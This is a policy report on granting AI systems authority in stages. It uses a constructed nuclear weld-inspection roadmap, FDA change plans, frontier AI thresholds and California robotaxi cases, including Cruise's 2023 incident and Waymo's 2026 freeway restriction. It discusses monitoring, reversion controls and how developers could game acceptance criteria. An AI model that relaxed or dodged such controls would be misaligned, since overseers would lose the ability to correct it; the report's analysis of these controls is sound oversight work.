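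The evidence field needs the most care. "The AI performs reliably in trials" is useless as a criterion because almost any result could satisfy it. "The AI finds 29 of 29 actionable defects in a blind trial, on new films chosen by the independent assessor" leaves much less room for dispute about whether it has been met.

The status field describes the criteria, not the AI. "Accepted" means that the people who will make the decision agree that meeting the criteria would be enough. "Provisional" means that they expect to revise the criteria. "No known method" means that nobody yet knows how to show that a system meets the stage's requirements. The most valuable stage in a roadmap may accurately have this status.

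The reviewer should be involved before the evidence arrives. *Guidance on producing an ISA plan for assessing a safety case*, from Britain's Institution of Engineering and Technology, covers the plan that an independent safety assessor (ISA) agrees in advance for judging a case. With new technology, it may be hard to find anyone both independent and competent. In that case, *Safety Demonstration of Innovative Technology in Nuclear Power Plants*, a draft guide from the International Atomic Energy Agency, recommends seeking advice from several organisations with related experience. It also recommends reviewing one frozen configuration and assessing any later change.

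### Keeping the roadmap out of today's argument

Each criterion should refer to a claim in the safety case. For the weld inspection AI, the present claim might be that radiographers find 90% of actionable defects while the AI runs in the background. The roadmap would contain a draft of the later claim, that the AI finds 90% by itself, and list the evidence needed to support it. The safety case can't rely on the draft claim until that evidence exists and the right people have accepted it.

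A simple check is to reread the safety case without the roadmap. If the argument no longer works, the dutyholder has been relying on improvements that don't exist yet. A team might do this unintentionally, by accepting a weak check on cleared films because better monitoring is due next year, or by tolerating a high rate of false alarms because the next model should fix it.

ONR expects a safety case to be forward-looking, and accepts that in early design it will be mostly a statement of intent, claims and principles. By the time a facility operates, the arguments and evidence must be fully developed. ONR also expects the dutyholder to work out how to control each hazard before the risk exists. On a licensed nuclear site, a move to a new stage would therefore need its own safety justification under the site's arrangements for modifications, even if the AI had met every criterion in the roadmap.

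In its sandbox report, ONR advises dutyholders to compare the risks and benefits of AI with the alternatives over the system's whole life. A company could therefore legitimately use the future stages of its roadmap to explain why it prefers a design that will eventually remove people from a radioactive area, but it would still have to show that the design is safe on its first day.

### Starting strict and relaxing on evidence

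ONR has given the clearest British advice on how such stages should progress. It considers it prudent to begin with stricter controls when an AI component's reliability is initially very uncertain. As operators learn more, they may be able to reduce or remove controls they can show are unnecessarily onerous. In ONR's example of waste sorting, early operation with controls that make the system fail safely would let operators measure how often the AI picks out the wrong item or misses the right one. Those rates would help them decide which controls to keep.

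The IAEA draft recommends a similar approach for new reactor technology in general. Where uncertainty remains, designers should consider conservative operating limits, a longer commissioning period or additional tests. They should also consider extra monitoring during the first period of operation to gain the knowledge they lack.

ONR adds that dutyholders may need to design this flexibility in from the start. A waste-sorting line, for example, might need space and shielding for a second gamma detector that measures whatever the AI leaves behind. Adding one after the line has become radioactive would be expensive and expose workers to radiation. For the weld system, the flexibility is mostly in the software. If the program displays the AI's answer as soon as a film opens, radiographers can never read the film uninfluenced by it. The dutyholder needs to be able to hide the answers, change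 the share of films that radiographers check, and rerun an old version of the model.

ONR does not specify how much evidence would justify relaxing a control. A record with no detected failures is weak evidence that a control can be relaxed. Suppose the AI misses ten defective welds in a year, and radiographers read a random 20% of the films it cleared and spot nine out of ten of the defects in them. There is still about a one in seven chance that they find none, and a manager could easily conclude from that result that the check was unnecessary.

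It also makes sense to relax one control at a time. If a site reduced both its sampling and its image-quality checks in the same month and performance then fell, staff would not know which to restore.

### A roadmap for the weld inspection AI

This table is a constructed example, and its numbers and dates are invented except for the 90% detection target. The dutyholder needs the evidence in each column before that stage begins. All confidence levels are 95%.

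| Field | 1. Running unseen | 2. Advising | 3. Clearing films, 20% sampled | 4. Clearing films, 1% sampled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Function and authority | Reads every film; radiographers never see its answers | Gives its answer after the radiographer has recorded a decision, which the radiographer may then change | Clears films; radiographers decide on those it flags | As stage 3 |
| Integrity claimed | None | None | Finds at least 90% of each type of actionable defect; no failure probability for plant risk calculations | Finds at least 95% of each type; no failure probability |
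| Operating domain | All weld films on the project | Metals, weld shapes and scanners tested in stage 1 | Those in the blind trial, and only welds whose failure would have minor consequences | As stage 3 |
| Controls in place | Radiographers read every film; the AI cannot write to inspection records | Radiographers read every film first; model frozen | Radiographers read flagged films and a random 20% of cleared ones, mixed together; 50 known defects each quarter; pressure tests | As stage 3, with a 1% sample |
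| Evidence required | Software tests showing that the AI cannot alter films or records | 21 of 22 defects found (shows 80%); no more than 38 false alarms on 1,000 sound films (shows under 5%); project films with confirmed answers | Blind trial on new films: 29 of 29 for each of three defect types; same limit on false alarms; trials with radiographers; ALARP comparison with stage 2 | Blind trial: 59 of 59 for each type; a way to show that the AI will not clear unfamiliar types of defect |
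| Decision and review | Inspection manager; reviewer from another project | Head of inspection; reviewer from another department | Site director; assessor from another organisation; ONR's permission where required | As stage 3 |
| Controls that may be relaxed | None | Hiding the AI's answers, once radiographers have recorded their own | Radiographers' reading of every film | Sample falls from 20% to 1% |
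| Reversion conditions | Switch off if answers reach radiographers or the record | To stage 1 if radiographers withdraw two correct findings in a quarter after seeing the AI's answer | To stage 2 if the AI misses nine of 50 known defects, clears an unfamiliar type of defect, or changes without approval | To stage 3 if it misses six of 50 or the sample contains a missed defect; to stage 2 for the stage 3 conditions |
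| Assumptions | These films resemble later ones | Radiographers read as carefully as before | Scanners unchanged; enough radiographers to resume reading every film within a week | As stage 3; radiographers keep their skill while reading few films |
| Review date | 30 June 2027 | 30 June 2027 | 31 December 2027 | 31 December 2027 |
| Status | Accepted | Provisional | Provisional | Detection rate: provisional. Unfamiliar defects: no known method |

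The requirement for advising is only 80% because a radiographer has already read the film. The AI can still do harm if its advice leads a radiographer to withdraw a correct finding, so the reversion condition for that stage depends more on the radiographers' decisions than on the AI's score.

If radiographers supply the correct answers for the project films from stage 1, a defective weld will count as sound when both they and the AI miss the defect. "Confirmed answers" therefore means that another method, such as ultrasound, has checked a selection of the welds, including some that everyone thought were sound.

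#### What each stage gains and loses

Suppose again that the project has 10,000 welds, 100 of them with actionable defects. Suppose also that the AI and the radiographers each find 90% of the defects in the films they read, and make mistakes independently of each other. The AI raises false alarms on 5% of sound films, and radiographers accept every correct flag.

| Stage | Films radiographers read | Defective welds missed |
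| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Running unseen | 10,000 | 10 |
| 2. Advising | 10,000 | 1 |
| 3. Clearing films, 20% sampled | about 2,470 | about 8 |
| 4. Clearing films, 1% sampled | about 680 | about 10 |

The advising stage saves no work but is much the safest, even though shared mistakes would push the real number of misses above one.

This makes the move to stage 3 legally difficult, because under ALARP the dutyholder would have to show that the cost of staying at stage 2 was grossly disproportionate to the safety benefit. At stage 2, radiographers read every film, which means reading about 7,500 more films than at stage 3 and catching about seven more defective welds. That is roughly 1,050 films, or about 90 hours of work at five minutes a film, for each extra defective weld caught. Ninety hours seems justified for a weld that holds radioactive coolant in a reactor but may well be disproportionate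 for a weld in a drain. The constructed roadmap therefore restricts stage 3 to welds whose failure would have minor consequences.

ALARP covers any reasonably practicable measure, whether or not a company has tried it, so it would not help the company to skip the advising stage for fear of establishing a better standard than it wants to keep.

Stage 4 saves only about 1,800 more film readings. An AI that found 92% of defects would make up for the smaller sample, and the table requires 95% to leave a margin. But the sample is also one of the few ways to discover a type of defect that nobody put in the test. Suppose five of the welds have cracks, which were absent from the training films, and the AI clears all five. Radiographers have about a 63% chance of finding at least one with a 20% sample, but only about 4% with a 1% sample. A blind trial of pores and wormholes can't make up for this,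 however many it includes, which is why part of stage 4 has the status "no known method". On these figures, the company should probably plan to stay at stage 3.

### Conditions for going back

A reversion condition needs a trigger, a destination, a time limit, and instructions for work the AI has already done. The trigger should be a number or an event that staff can recognise without a meeting. For stage 3, it is nine or more missed defects out of 50 in a quarter. A detector with a true detection rate of 95% would almost never miss that many, while one with a rate of 80% would do so in about 69% of quarters. Six to eight misses would still lead to an investigation, and radiographers would read any films that might be affected.

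The system may fail for some time before anyone notices. With 2,500 films a quarter, a fault that began just after one check could affect more than 2,300 cleared films by the next. The dutyholder has to keep those films, know which version of the AI cleared them, and have people available to reread them.

A return to stage 2 could fail for lack of staff. Radiographers read about 680 films a year at stage 4 and would have to read 10,000 at stage 2, nearly 15 times as many. If the company has let most of its radiographers go, managers will have to choose between stopping the project and finding reasons why the trigger doesn't apply. The roadmap should therefore name the people who would read the films, or state that welding stops until they are available.

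*Safe-SDL* requires an automatic return to a lower level after any breach of the system's limits, as well as after an incident. It also proposes restricting operations when a simulation of the laboratory and the real measurements keep disagreeing, even if nothing has gone wrong. This is worth copying because the disagreement can give warning before an incident. Other triggers that need no incident include a missed review date, a supplier's unannounced update, and a quarter in which nobody ran the check.

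Moving the system forward on the roadmap should be harder than moving it back. An advance needs evidence, an independent review and a senior decision, but any radiographer should be able to send the system back, at least until somebody has investigated.

### The FDA's change control plans

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already accepts some criteria for future changes in advance. Normally, a medical device manufacturer has to submit a significant change for review before selling the new version. With a predetermined change control plan, the FDA reviews the planned changes together with the original device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission, as long as it follows the plan. Congress gave the FDA explicit authority to approve these plans in December 2022. The FDA issued its final guidance for AI devices in December 2024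 and reissued it in August 2025.

A plan has three parts. Applied to the weld AI, with retraining for a new scanner as the planned change, they might look like this:

- Description of modifications: developers will retrain the model on films from one named type of scanner. Its purpose and the list of defects will stay the same.
- Modification protocol: this sets out how the developers will collect data, retrain, test and release the new version. The new model must pass the blind trial on films from both scanners, and if it fails, the old one stays in use.
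- Impact assessment: retraining could make the model worse on films from the old scanner. The protocol deals with this by testing both, and radiographers read all films from the new scanner for the first month.

Caption Guidance, software that helps people without specialist ultrasound training take usable images of the heart, is an early device with such arrangements. When the FDA authorised it in February 2020, the conditions included a protocol for future changes, with the measures, acceptance criteria and analysis methods for testing those changes.

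The FDA's approach suits changes within a stage better than moves between stages. Under the guidance, modifications should be few, specific and testable by the manufacturer, and they must keep the device within its intended use. Retraining for a new scanner could qualify. Moving a system from advising radiographers to clearing films by itself would change its intended use, and would probably need a new submission. So the plans are a good precedent for writing exact criteria in advance, but a weaker one for increasing an AI system's authority.

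### Thresholds at frontier AI developers

The companies that develop the most capable general-purpose models also publish conditions in advance, but these are mostly conditions for adding controls, whereas the weld roadmap removes a control when the AI passes a test. Under OpenAI's framework of April 2025, a model with "High" capability needs sufficient safeguards before deployment, and one with "Critical" capability also needs them during development. Google DeepMind uses "critical capability levels" in a similar way. A developer can also rewrite its own policy. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced a policy that had committed it to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models with one that leaves it more discretion. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes adding safety cases to such frameworks. The developer would prepare one before a major decision, a third party would review it,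 and the board or a regulator would receive it. This would make the frameworks more like the weld roadmap, in which an outsider examines the evidence before anything changes.

### Objections to setting criteria in advance

#### The criteria will go out of date

A criterion written now could turn out to be needlessly strict if assurance techniques improve, or too weak if engineers discover a new way for models to fail. Adelard opposes fixed levels of difficulty partly because techniques may improve.

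Review dates deal with much of this, provided the criteria lapse when nobody renews them. ONR normally expects a full periodic review of a nuclear safety case at least every ten years, which would be far too slow for AI. The dutyholder should be able to tighten a criterion at any time, but should loosen one only with a written reason, with the independent assessor's agreement, and before anyone has seen the results of the next trial. Otherwise, the dutyholder could call a criterion out of date because the system had failed to meet it.

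#### People will game them

NCC Group, Adelard's parent company, warns in *Goal-based regulation* that a business can interpret "safe enough" to suit its financial interests. The risk is greatest when a regulator reduces safety to a single metric. A shipping company, for example, might point to its average incident rate and ignore near misses in crowded waters. NCC Group concludes that regulators must make sure nobody can game the way they measure whether a system is safe enough.

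Developers of the weld AI could choose easy films, reclassify awkward defects as acceptable, or repeat the blind trial until some version passed. The constructed roadmap makes this harder by requiring a result for each type of defect and a limit on false alarms. Developers can know the pass mark, but the assessor should choose the trial films, keep them secret and count every attempt.

These precautions don't help if the criterion is badly chosen. A requirement to find 90% of pores counts a pore that barely matters the same as one that could cause a leak. Engineers who understand the welds have to decide which pores matter when they write the criterion, and the assessor should challenge them on that decision.

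#### A list of stages creates pressure to advance

People tend to read a sequence of stages as a schedule. Before the space shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, NASA managers had set 19 February 2004 as the date for completing a core part of the International Space Station and distributed a screensaver that counted down to it. The accident investigation board found that pressure to meet this date had influenced managers' decisions.

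The weld project in the constructed example would have a similar problem, because the AI saves no reading time until stage 3. If the budget already includes that saving, managers will see every month at stage 2 as a delay.

*Safe-SDL* bases each advance on demonstrated competence rather than a timetable. A dutyholder can follow this by giving dates for reviews but none for advances, and by treating "stay at this stage" as a normal result of a review. The business case should also work at the current stage. (If an AI system that only advises isn't worth its cost, the company should know that before it buys one.)

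This is probably the most serious objection, because most of the pressure comes from budgets and careers, which a safety document does not control. But a company without a roadmap would face the same pressure, and its engineers would have no agreed criterion to cite when they wanted to say no.

#### It looks like a promise of approval

A company that spends two years meeting published criteria will expect permission at the end. ONR avoids promising this, even for the proposals in its own sandbox.

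The roadmap should therefore record who has accepted each criterion and when. Acceptance by the site's head of inspection is very different from acceptance by ONR, and stage 1 in the constructed example has only the first. The decision-maker must also remain free to refuse if a new hazard appears, even when the AI has met every criterion. The FDA offers manufacturers more certainty, but only for a few narrow changes that it has already examined in detail. A nuclear company that wants to give its AI more authority will probably have to invest without that certainty. Its main way to reduce the risk is to show the regulator the criteria before collecting the evidence.

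## What has happened when road vehicles were accepted in stages?

Driverless cars are the best test so far of accepting an AI-enabled system in stages, because they have covered hundreds of millions of miles. California has granted permissions step by step since 2014. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has published its method for approving new software and its crash record. Regulators withdrew permissions from Cruise in 2023 and from Waymo in November 2026.

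### California's permits

A driverless taxi company in California needs permission from the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to drive its cars on public roads, and from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) to carry paying passengers in them.

The DMV's first rules, in September 2014, allowed testing only with a driver behind the wheel. Rules for driverless testing and public use followed in April 2018, according to PropertyCasualty360's *California DMV approves driverless testing and public use rules for autonomous vehicles* (2018). That October, Waymo received the first driverless testing permit, which already covered some highways, according to Automotive Fleet's *California Approves Waymo's Autonomous Vehicle Testing* (2018). CPUC's *Order Modifying Certain Holdings of Decision 20-11-046 and Denying Rehearing* describes the commission's own steps, which were two pilot programmes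 followed by permission to charge fares for rides with and without a driver.

In April 2026 the DMV adopted stricter rules. California DMV's *Order to Adopt Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* covers testing, and California DMV's *Order to Adopt Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* covers public use. For an ordinary car that needs no driver, the steps are:

| Step | What the company must have done | Main limits |
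| --- | --- | --- |
| Testing with a driver | Tested the car in controlled conditions that resemble its operating domain; described its safety case | A trained driver supervises; no fares |
| Driverless testing | Driven 50,000 test miles with a driver, throughout the operating domain; described its safety case, now including remote support | No fares |
| Deployment | Driven 50,000 test miles under the driverless permit; reported crashes, hard braking and immobilised cars; satisfied the DMV that there is no "unreasonable risk" | Approved conditions only; fares need the CPUC's permission |
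| Larger operating domain, such as a new type of road | Driven 25,000 test miles; updated its safety case | Approved conditions only |

The mileage requirements are useful mainly for exposing obvious faults, and they can't show that a car is safe. By the zero-failure formula, 50,000 miles without an injury crash supports a claim of less than one such crash per 17,000 miles or so, while human drivers typically go a few hundred thousand miles between injury crashes.

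So the argument depends mostly on the safety case. The rules list 14 topics for it, from remote operation to cybersecurity, and require evidence of "artificial intelligence safety". But the company submits a description of the case and its evidence, and that description may leave out details a reviewer would want. *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), from the law firm Covington, points out that "unreasonable risk" is undefined and that the DMV has wide discretion over permits. Even so, California asks for much more than the federal government, which only encourages manufacturers to publish voluntary self-assessments and does not approve them.

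The rules also list seven changes that need a new application, including a new type of road, a new area, different operating hours, and an increase of more than 15 mph in top speed. New driving software is not on the list, so a company can retrain its AI and release the result without a new application, as long as the cars stay within their approved conditions. For most updates, the company's own acceptance criteria are the main check.

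### How Waymo approves a release

Waymo set out its safety case method in *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023). As Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2024), in *Expanding the classical V-model for the development of complex systems incorporating AI*, explain, Waymo divides hazards into three layers:

- Architecture: faults in the car's equipment and design, such as a failed sensor.
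- Behaviour: bad driving by a car whose equipment is working, such as pulling out too close to another vehicle.
- Operations in service: problems in running the fleet, such as a car that blocks a fire engine.

Waymo chooses indicators and acceptance criteria for each layer. Reviewers then work from the top of the case to check that the criteria are suitable and complete, and from the bottom to check that the evidence is sound and represents the conditions of use.

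Before deployment, Waymo treats the criteria as predictions. If, to use invented figures, simulation and road tests predicted 0.5 injury crashes per million miles, Waymo would expect about five in the first 10 million miles. If there were 12, the prediction would almost certainly be wrong, because a fleet with the predicted rate would have 12 or more less than 1% of the time. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes this kind of check, which uses monitoring to find out whether the cars meet the metrics on which their approval was based. The check works well for common events, but much less well for rare ones such as fatal crashes.

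Waymo's second paper, *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (2025), treats the decision to approve a particular software release as an assessment of the risk that would remain if the release went into service. The criteria include predicted collision risk, tests of collision avoidance, compliance with road rules, and behaviour around pedestrians and cyclists. Waymo does not publish its pass marks, so outsiders cannot tell how strict the criteria are or whether a release only just met them.

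One published benchmark is a model of a human driver who is never impaired and always watches the road. In 2022 Waymo reported that, in simulations based on real fatal crashes, this model driver would have prevented 62.5% of the collisions and Waymo's software would have prevented 75%. The benchmark is more demanding than an average driver, but the simulations cover only situations that human drivers have already got into.

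Ullrich and colleagues describe a different approach at Tesla, which ran new neural networks silently in customers' cars and used more than 200 triggers to pick out cases where a network might be wrong. This resembles the first stage of the weld roadmap, where the AI reads films but nobody sees its answers. According to Ullrich and colleagues, Tesla had published no safety argument for moving from silent testing to operation.

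### The crash record

Waymo's latest analysis covers more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. Its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have been, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026).

In an earlier study, Waymo researchers Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) compared Waymo's crashes over 56.7 million miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin with those of human drivers, and found that Waymo had 79% fewer injury crashes. They counted every Waymo crash in the reports that companies must file with the federal government, regardless of fault. They calculated the human rate from police records and mileage estimates for the same areas, included only passenger vehicles on ordinary streets, and adjusted the rate for the places where Waymo drives most.

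They also raised the human rate to account for injury crashes that people don't report to the police, which a federal estimate puts at about 32% of all injury crashes. If the 2026 analysis used the same correction, leaving it out would reduce the 82% to about 74%, which is still a large difference.

Waymo chose the method, but others can check the crash reports. Insurance claims support the same conclusion. Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re found two bodily injury claims over 25.3 million miles; human drivers would have had about 26 over the same distance.

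The result is strong evidence that crashes involving Waymo's cars have caused fewer injuries in the places where the cars drove, with support from the company's remote staff. It is weaker evidence on three other points.

#### Fatal crashes

At the usual American rate, human drivers would have had about three fatal crashes in 270 million miles. With such small numbers, it is hard to distinguish a fleet twice as safe as human drivers from one that is only as safe. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, and one person died. The Waymo was not at fault, but a comparison that counts crashes regardless of blame has to include this one.

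#### New types of road

Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025 and suspended them in May 2026. The record to June 2026 therefore includes only about six months of public freeway service. Because city streets dominate that record, its average could hide a serious problem on freeways, where speeds are higher and workers may be standing in lanes that were open an hour earlier.

#### Dangerous events without injuries

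A car that drives through a construction site and hits nobody adds miles to the record but no injury crash, so if anything it makes the average injury-crash rate look slightly better.

### Cruise in 2023

Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, applied to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) for permission to run a driverless passenger service on 5 November 2021, according to the CPUC's *Phase I Driverless Autonomous Vehicle Deployment Program Advice Letter Status*. In August 2023 the CPUC let Cruise charge fares throughout San Francisco at any hour. About a week later, a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, and the company halved its fleet at the request of the California Department of Motor Vehicles.

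On 2 October a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, throwing her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked, struck her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car began to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

Pulling over was a safety measure, and California's rules still require companies to describe how a car will stop after a failure, including moving it away from traffic where practicable. Moving the car is usually sensible, but it is the wrong response when somebody is underneath. The fallback therefore had a hazard that normal driving did not. The published requirements included a criterion for reaching a safe place, but none for checking that it was safe to move.

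On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing, mainly on the grounds that the cars were not safe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The DMV said Cruise had first shown it a video that ended before the dragging. A law firm hired by Cruise later found that staff had tried to play the whole video, perhaps over a poor internet connection, but had not told officials about the dragging.

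Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how they respond after a collision. This corrected the immediate fault but did not restore the permits. The DMV set no end date for the suspension and said Cruise would have to meet its requirements before getting them back. In 2024 Cruise resumed driving with people behind the wheel, but General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December, before Cruise had regained its driverless permits.

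A technical fix alone would probably not have satisfied the regulator. Much of a safety case is evidence that only the company holds, so an omission about one crash casts doubt on the rest of that evidence. Under the 2026 rules, misrepresenting safety information is grounds for immediate suspension.

### Waymo's freeway driving in 2026

In November 2025 the California DMV expanded the area where Waymo could operate to the entire Bay Area, Sacramento and nearly all of Southern California, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*. Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public the same month.

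On 18 May 2026 Waymo's cars drove into active construction zones on freeways. Waymo stopped its freeway service, and the DMV imposed restrictions and corrective actions. Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis in June to prevent a recurrence, TechCrunch reported. Its cars were returning to freeways by 29 July (Holt, 2026, *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*).

It happened again about 15 weeks later, when three Waymo cars entered a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame and another appeared to try to get past a highway patrol vehicle that was holding back traffic. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that the DMV cited both incidents when it barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. Waymo says nobody was hurt and its cars hit nothing.

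The DMV's rules allow immediate restrictions for an "imminent hazard", which means a substantial likelihood of severe injury before an investigation could finish. The rules also let it restrict one type of road and leave the rest of the permit in place. *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that the freeway restriction covers both public service and driverless testing. Waymo said it would continue freeway testing with trained specialists, according to EconoTimes' *Waymo Pauses Commercial Freeway Rides After California DMV Restriction* (2026). Its freeway driving therefore returned to the first stage, while its city service remained at the last.

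Waymo then paused freeway rides elsewhere too. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that the company had offered them in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. California has no authority over Phoenix, Miami or Austin, but a fault in shared driving software would probably affect those cities as well.

#### Did any criterion cover the closures?

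Companies have to certify that their cars are designed to detect and respond to road situations in compliance with traffic law. They must also have a process for keeping maps up to date. These general requirements don't include a test for construction closures or a maximum failure rate. The 2026 rules are more specific about heavy trucks, for which companies must identify, as part of the operating domain, how the trucks will deal with road construction and closures.

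Waymo's own criteria include compliance with road rules, but it is not public whether they had a separate pass mark for freeway closures. After May, the company and the DMV both knew about the hazard. The November incidents therefore suggest that they accepted a fix without enough evidence that it worked in the full range of closures. (The later closure may have differed in some important way from those in May.)

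#### What Waymo has to show

The DMV says the restriction will last until Waymo demonstrates effective corrective action. Under the rules, Waymo must submit data describing how it has dealt with the deficiencies, and the DMV must lift the restriction once it is satisfied. The rules set no minimum distance or pass mark. These written requirements are less demanding than those for a first application to use a new type of road, which needs 25,000 test miles and an updated safety case. The DMV can still demand more evidence, and it has good reason to after the events of May.

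A checkable criterion might require the cars to pass 299 varied closures on a test track without entering any. That would support a failure probability below 1% per closure, if the track represented real roads well. But a fleet that met 1,000 closures a week could still enter up to ten of them. Waymo would probably also need protection that doesn't depend on the AI recognising cones, such as a live list of closures from the highway authority. The list would miss closures that nobody had recorded, but its mistakes would have different causes from the AI's.

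The restriction was apparently still in force in early December 2026. Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026) reported at the end of November that one of the two new recalls had no fix yet. California can immediately suspend affected cars while a recall of their automated driving system is open, so the lack of a fix could put service on other roads at risk, as well as on freeways.

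### Reporting from the road

California's 2026 rules require companies to report crashes and to file quarterly reports on miles driven and cars that become stuck in traffic. Police can issue a notice when a driverless car appears to break a traffic law, and the company must pass the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or 24 if the officer marks it as urgent. These reports act as safety performance indicators, though the rules don't tie each one to a claim in the safety case.

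The California DMV no longer has companies report disengagements, a well-known indicator that counted the occasions when the automated system stopped driving during a test. The DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that stakeholders wanted reports of system failures instead, because many disengagements were routine and unrelated to safety. Counting disengagements also rewarded companies for telling test drivers to intervene less. The usefulness of the new reports depends on how consistently companies decide what counts as a failure.

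#### The UN regulation

The United Nations forum that sets vehicle standards began with a narrow system, automated lane keeping. Its Regulation No. 157, in force since January 2021, at first allowed the system only up to 60 km/h. In January 2026, the forum's expert group agreed a draft of a much broader regulation on automated driving. The draft then went to the forum for a final vote due in June, and approval would allow the regulation to take effect in early 2027.

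The draft combines four kinds of evidence: an audit of the manufacturer's safety management, a safety case, tests on tracks and real roads, and monitoring in service. Manufacturers must report serious events as well as regular results. The authority can then compare the safety case with what happens later, which a single approval test would not allow. Another version is for countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

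#### Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to publish safety principles designed to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. That is a higher standard than the average driver in Waymo's comparison, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. An 82% reduction may well meet the higher standard, but the figure alone does not establish that it does.

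A company must be responsible for how each authorised vehicle drives. If nobody in the vehicle has to be ready to take over, a licensed operator is responsible for the journey. The Law Commissions, whose work led to the Act, recommended that companies submit a safety case, but Parliament left the detailed requirements to regulations. The government has been aiming to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027.

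The Act gives regulators powers to demand information, issue fines, and suspend or withdraw an authorisation. Independent inspectors can investigate incidents to learn from them, without assigning blame. A company commits a crime if it gives false safety information or withholds relevant information, and the penalties are heavier if somebody is later killed or seriously injured. These provisions address the failure to disclose information, which did the most damage to Cruise's relationship with its regulator.

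### What carries over to nuclear sites

The mileage evidence does not carry over to nuclear work. Waymo gives more than half a million rides a week, while a crane making one lift an hour, day and night, would take 57 years to make half a million lifts. Nuclear companies also seldom have a large record of people doing exactly the same task, so they cannot easily make a claim like "82% fewer".

Small numbers also make it harder to check a fix. Waymo's problem with closures took about 15 weeks to reappear across a large fleet. If a nuclear system met the difficult condition a hundred times less often, the same fault could take about 29 years to reappear. A dutyholder can't wait that long, so it has to create the condition in a simulator or on a test rig before it restores the AI's authority.

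A fleet's size can also be misleading. The three cars that entered the closure near Burlingame presumably ran the same driving software, so one fault may explain all three entries. Copies of one inspection model at several nuclear sites would likewise share any weakness. If the model fails at one site, the other sites should restrict it until they know why, as Waymo did outside California.

The practice of granting permission separately for each operating domain transfers well to the weld inspection AI. California decides separately whether to allow vehicles on each new type of road, and can withdraw permission for one type without affecting the others. The equivalent for weld inspection would be separate permission for each metal or type of scanner, so that a problem confined to one need not stop the AI's use on the rest.

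Nuclear sites can also follow the DMV in using events in which nobody was hurt. Because demands on the crane's limiter are rare, a dutyholder should investigate each time it has to stop the AI, even when it works.

Going back to an earlier stage is easier for a taxi company than for a waste plant. Waymo can keep its service running by sending its cars along city streets, although the journeys are longer. A waste plant that has replaced its manual line may have nowhere else to send the drums.
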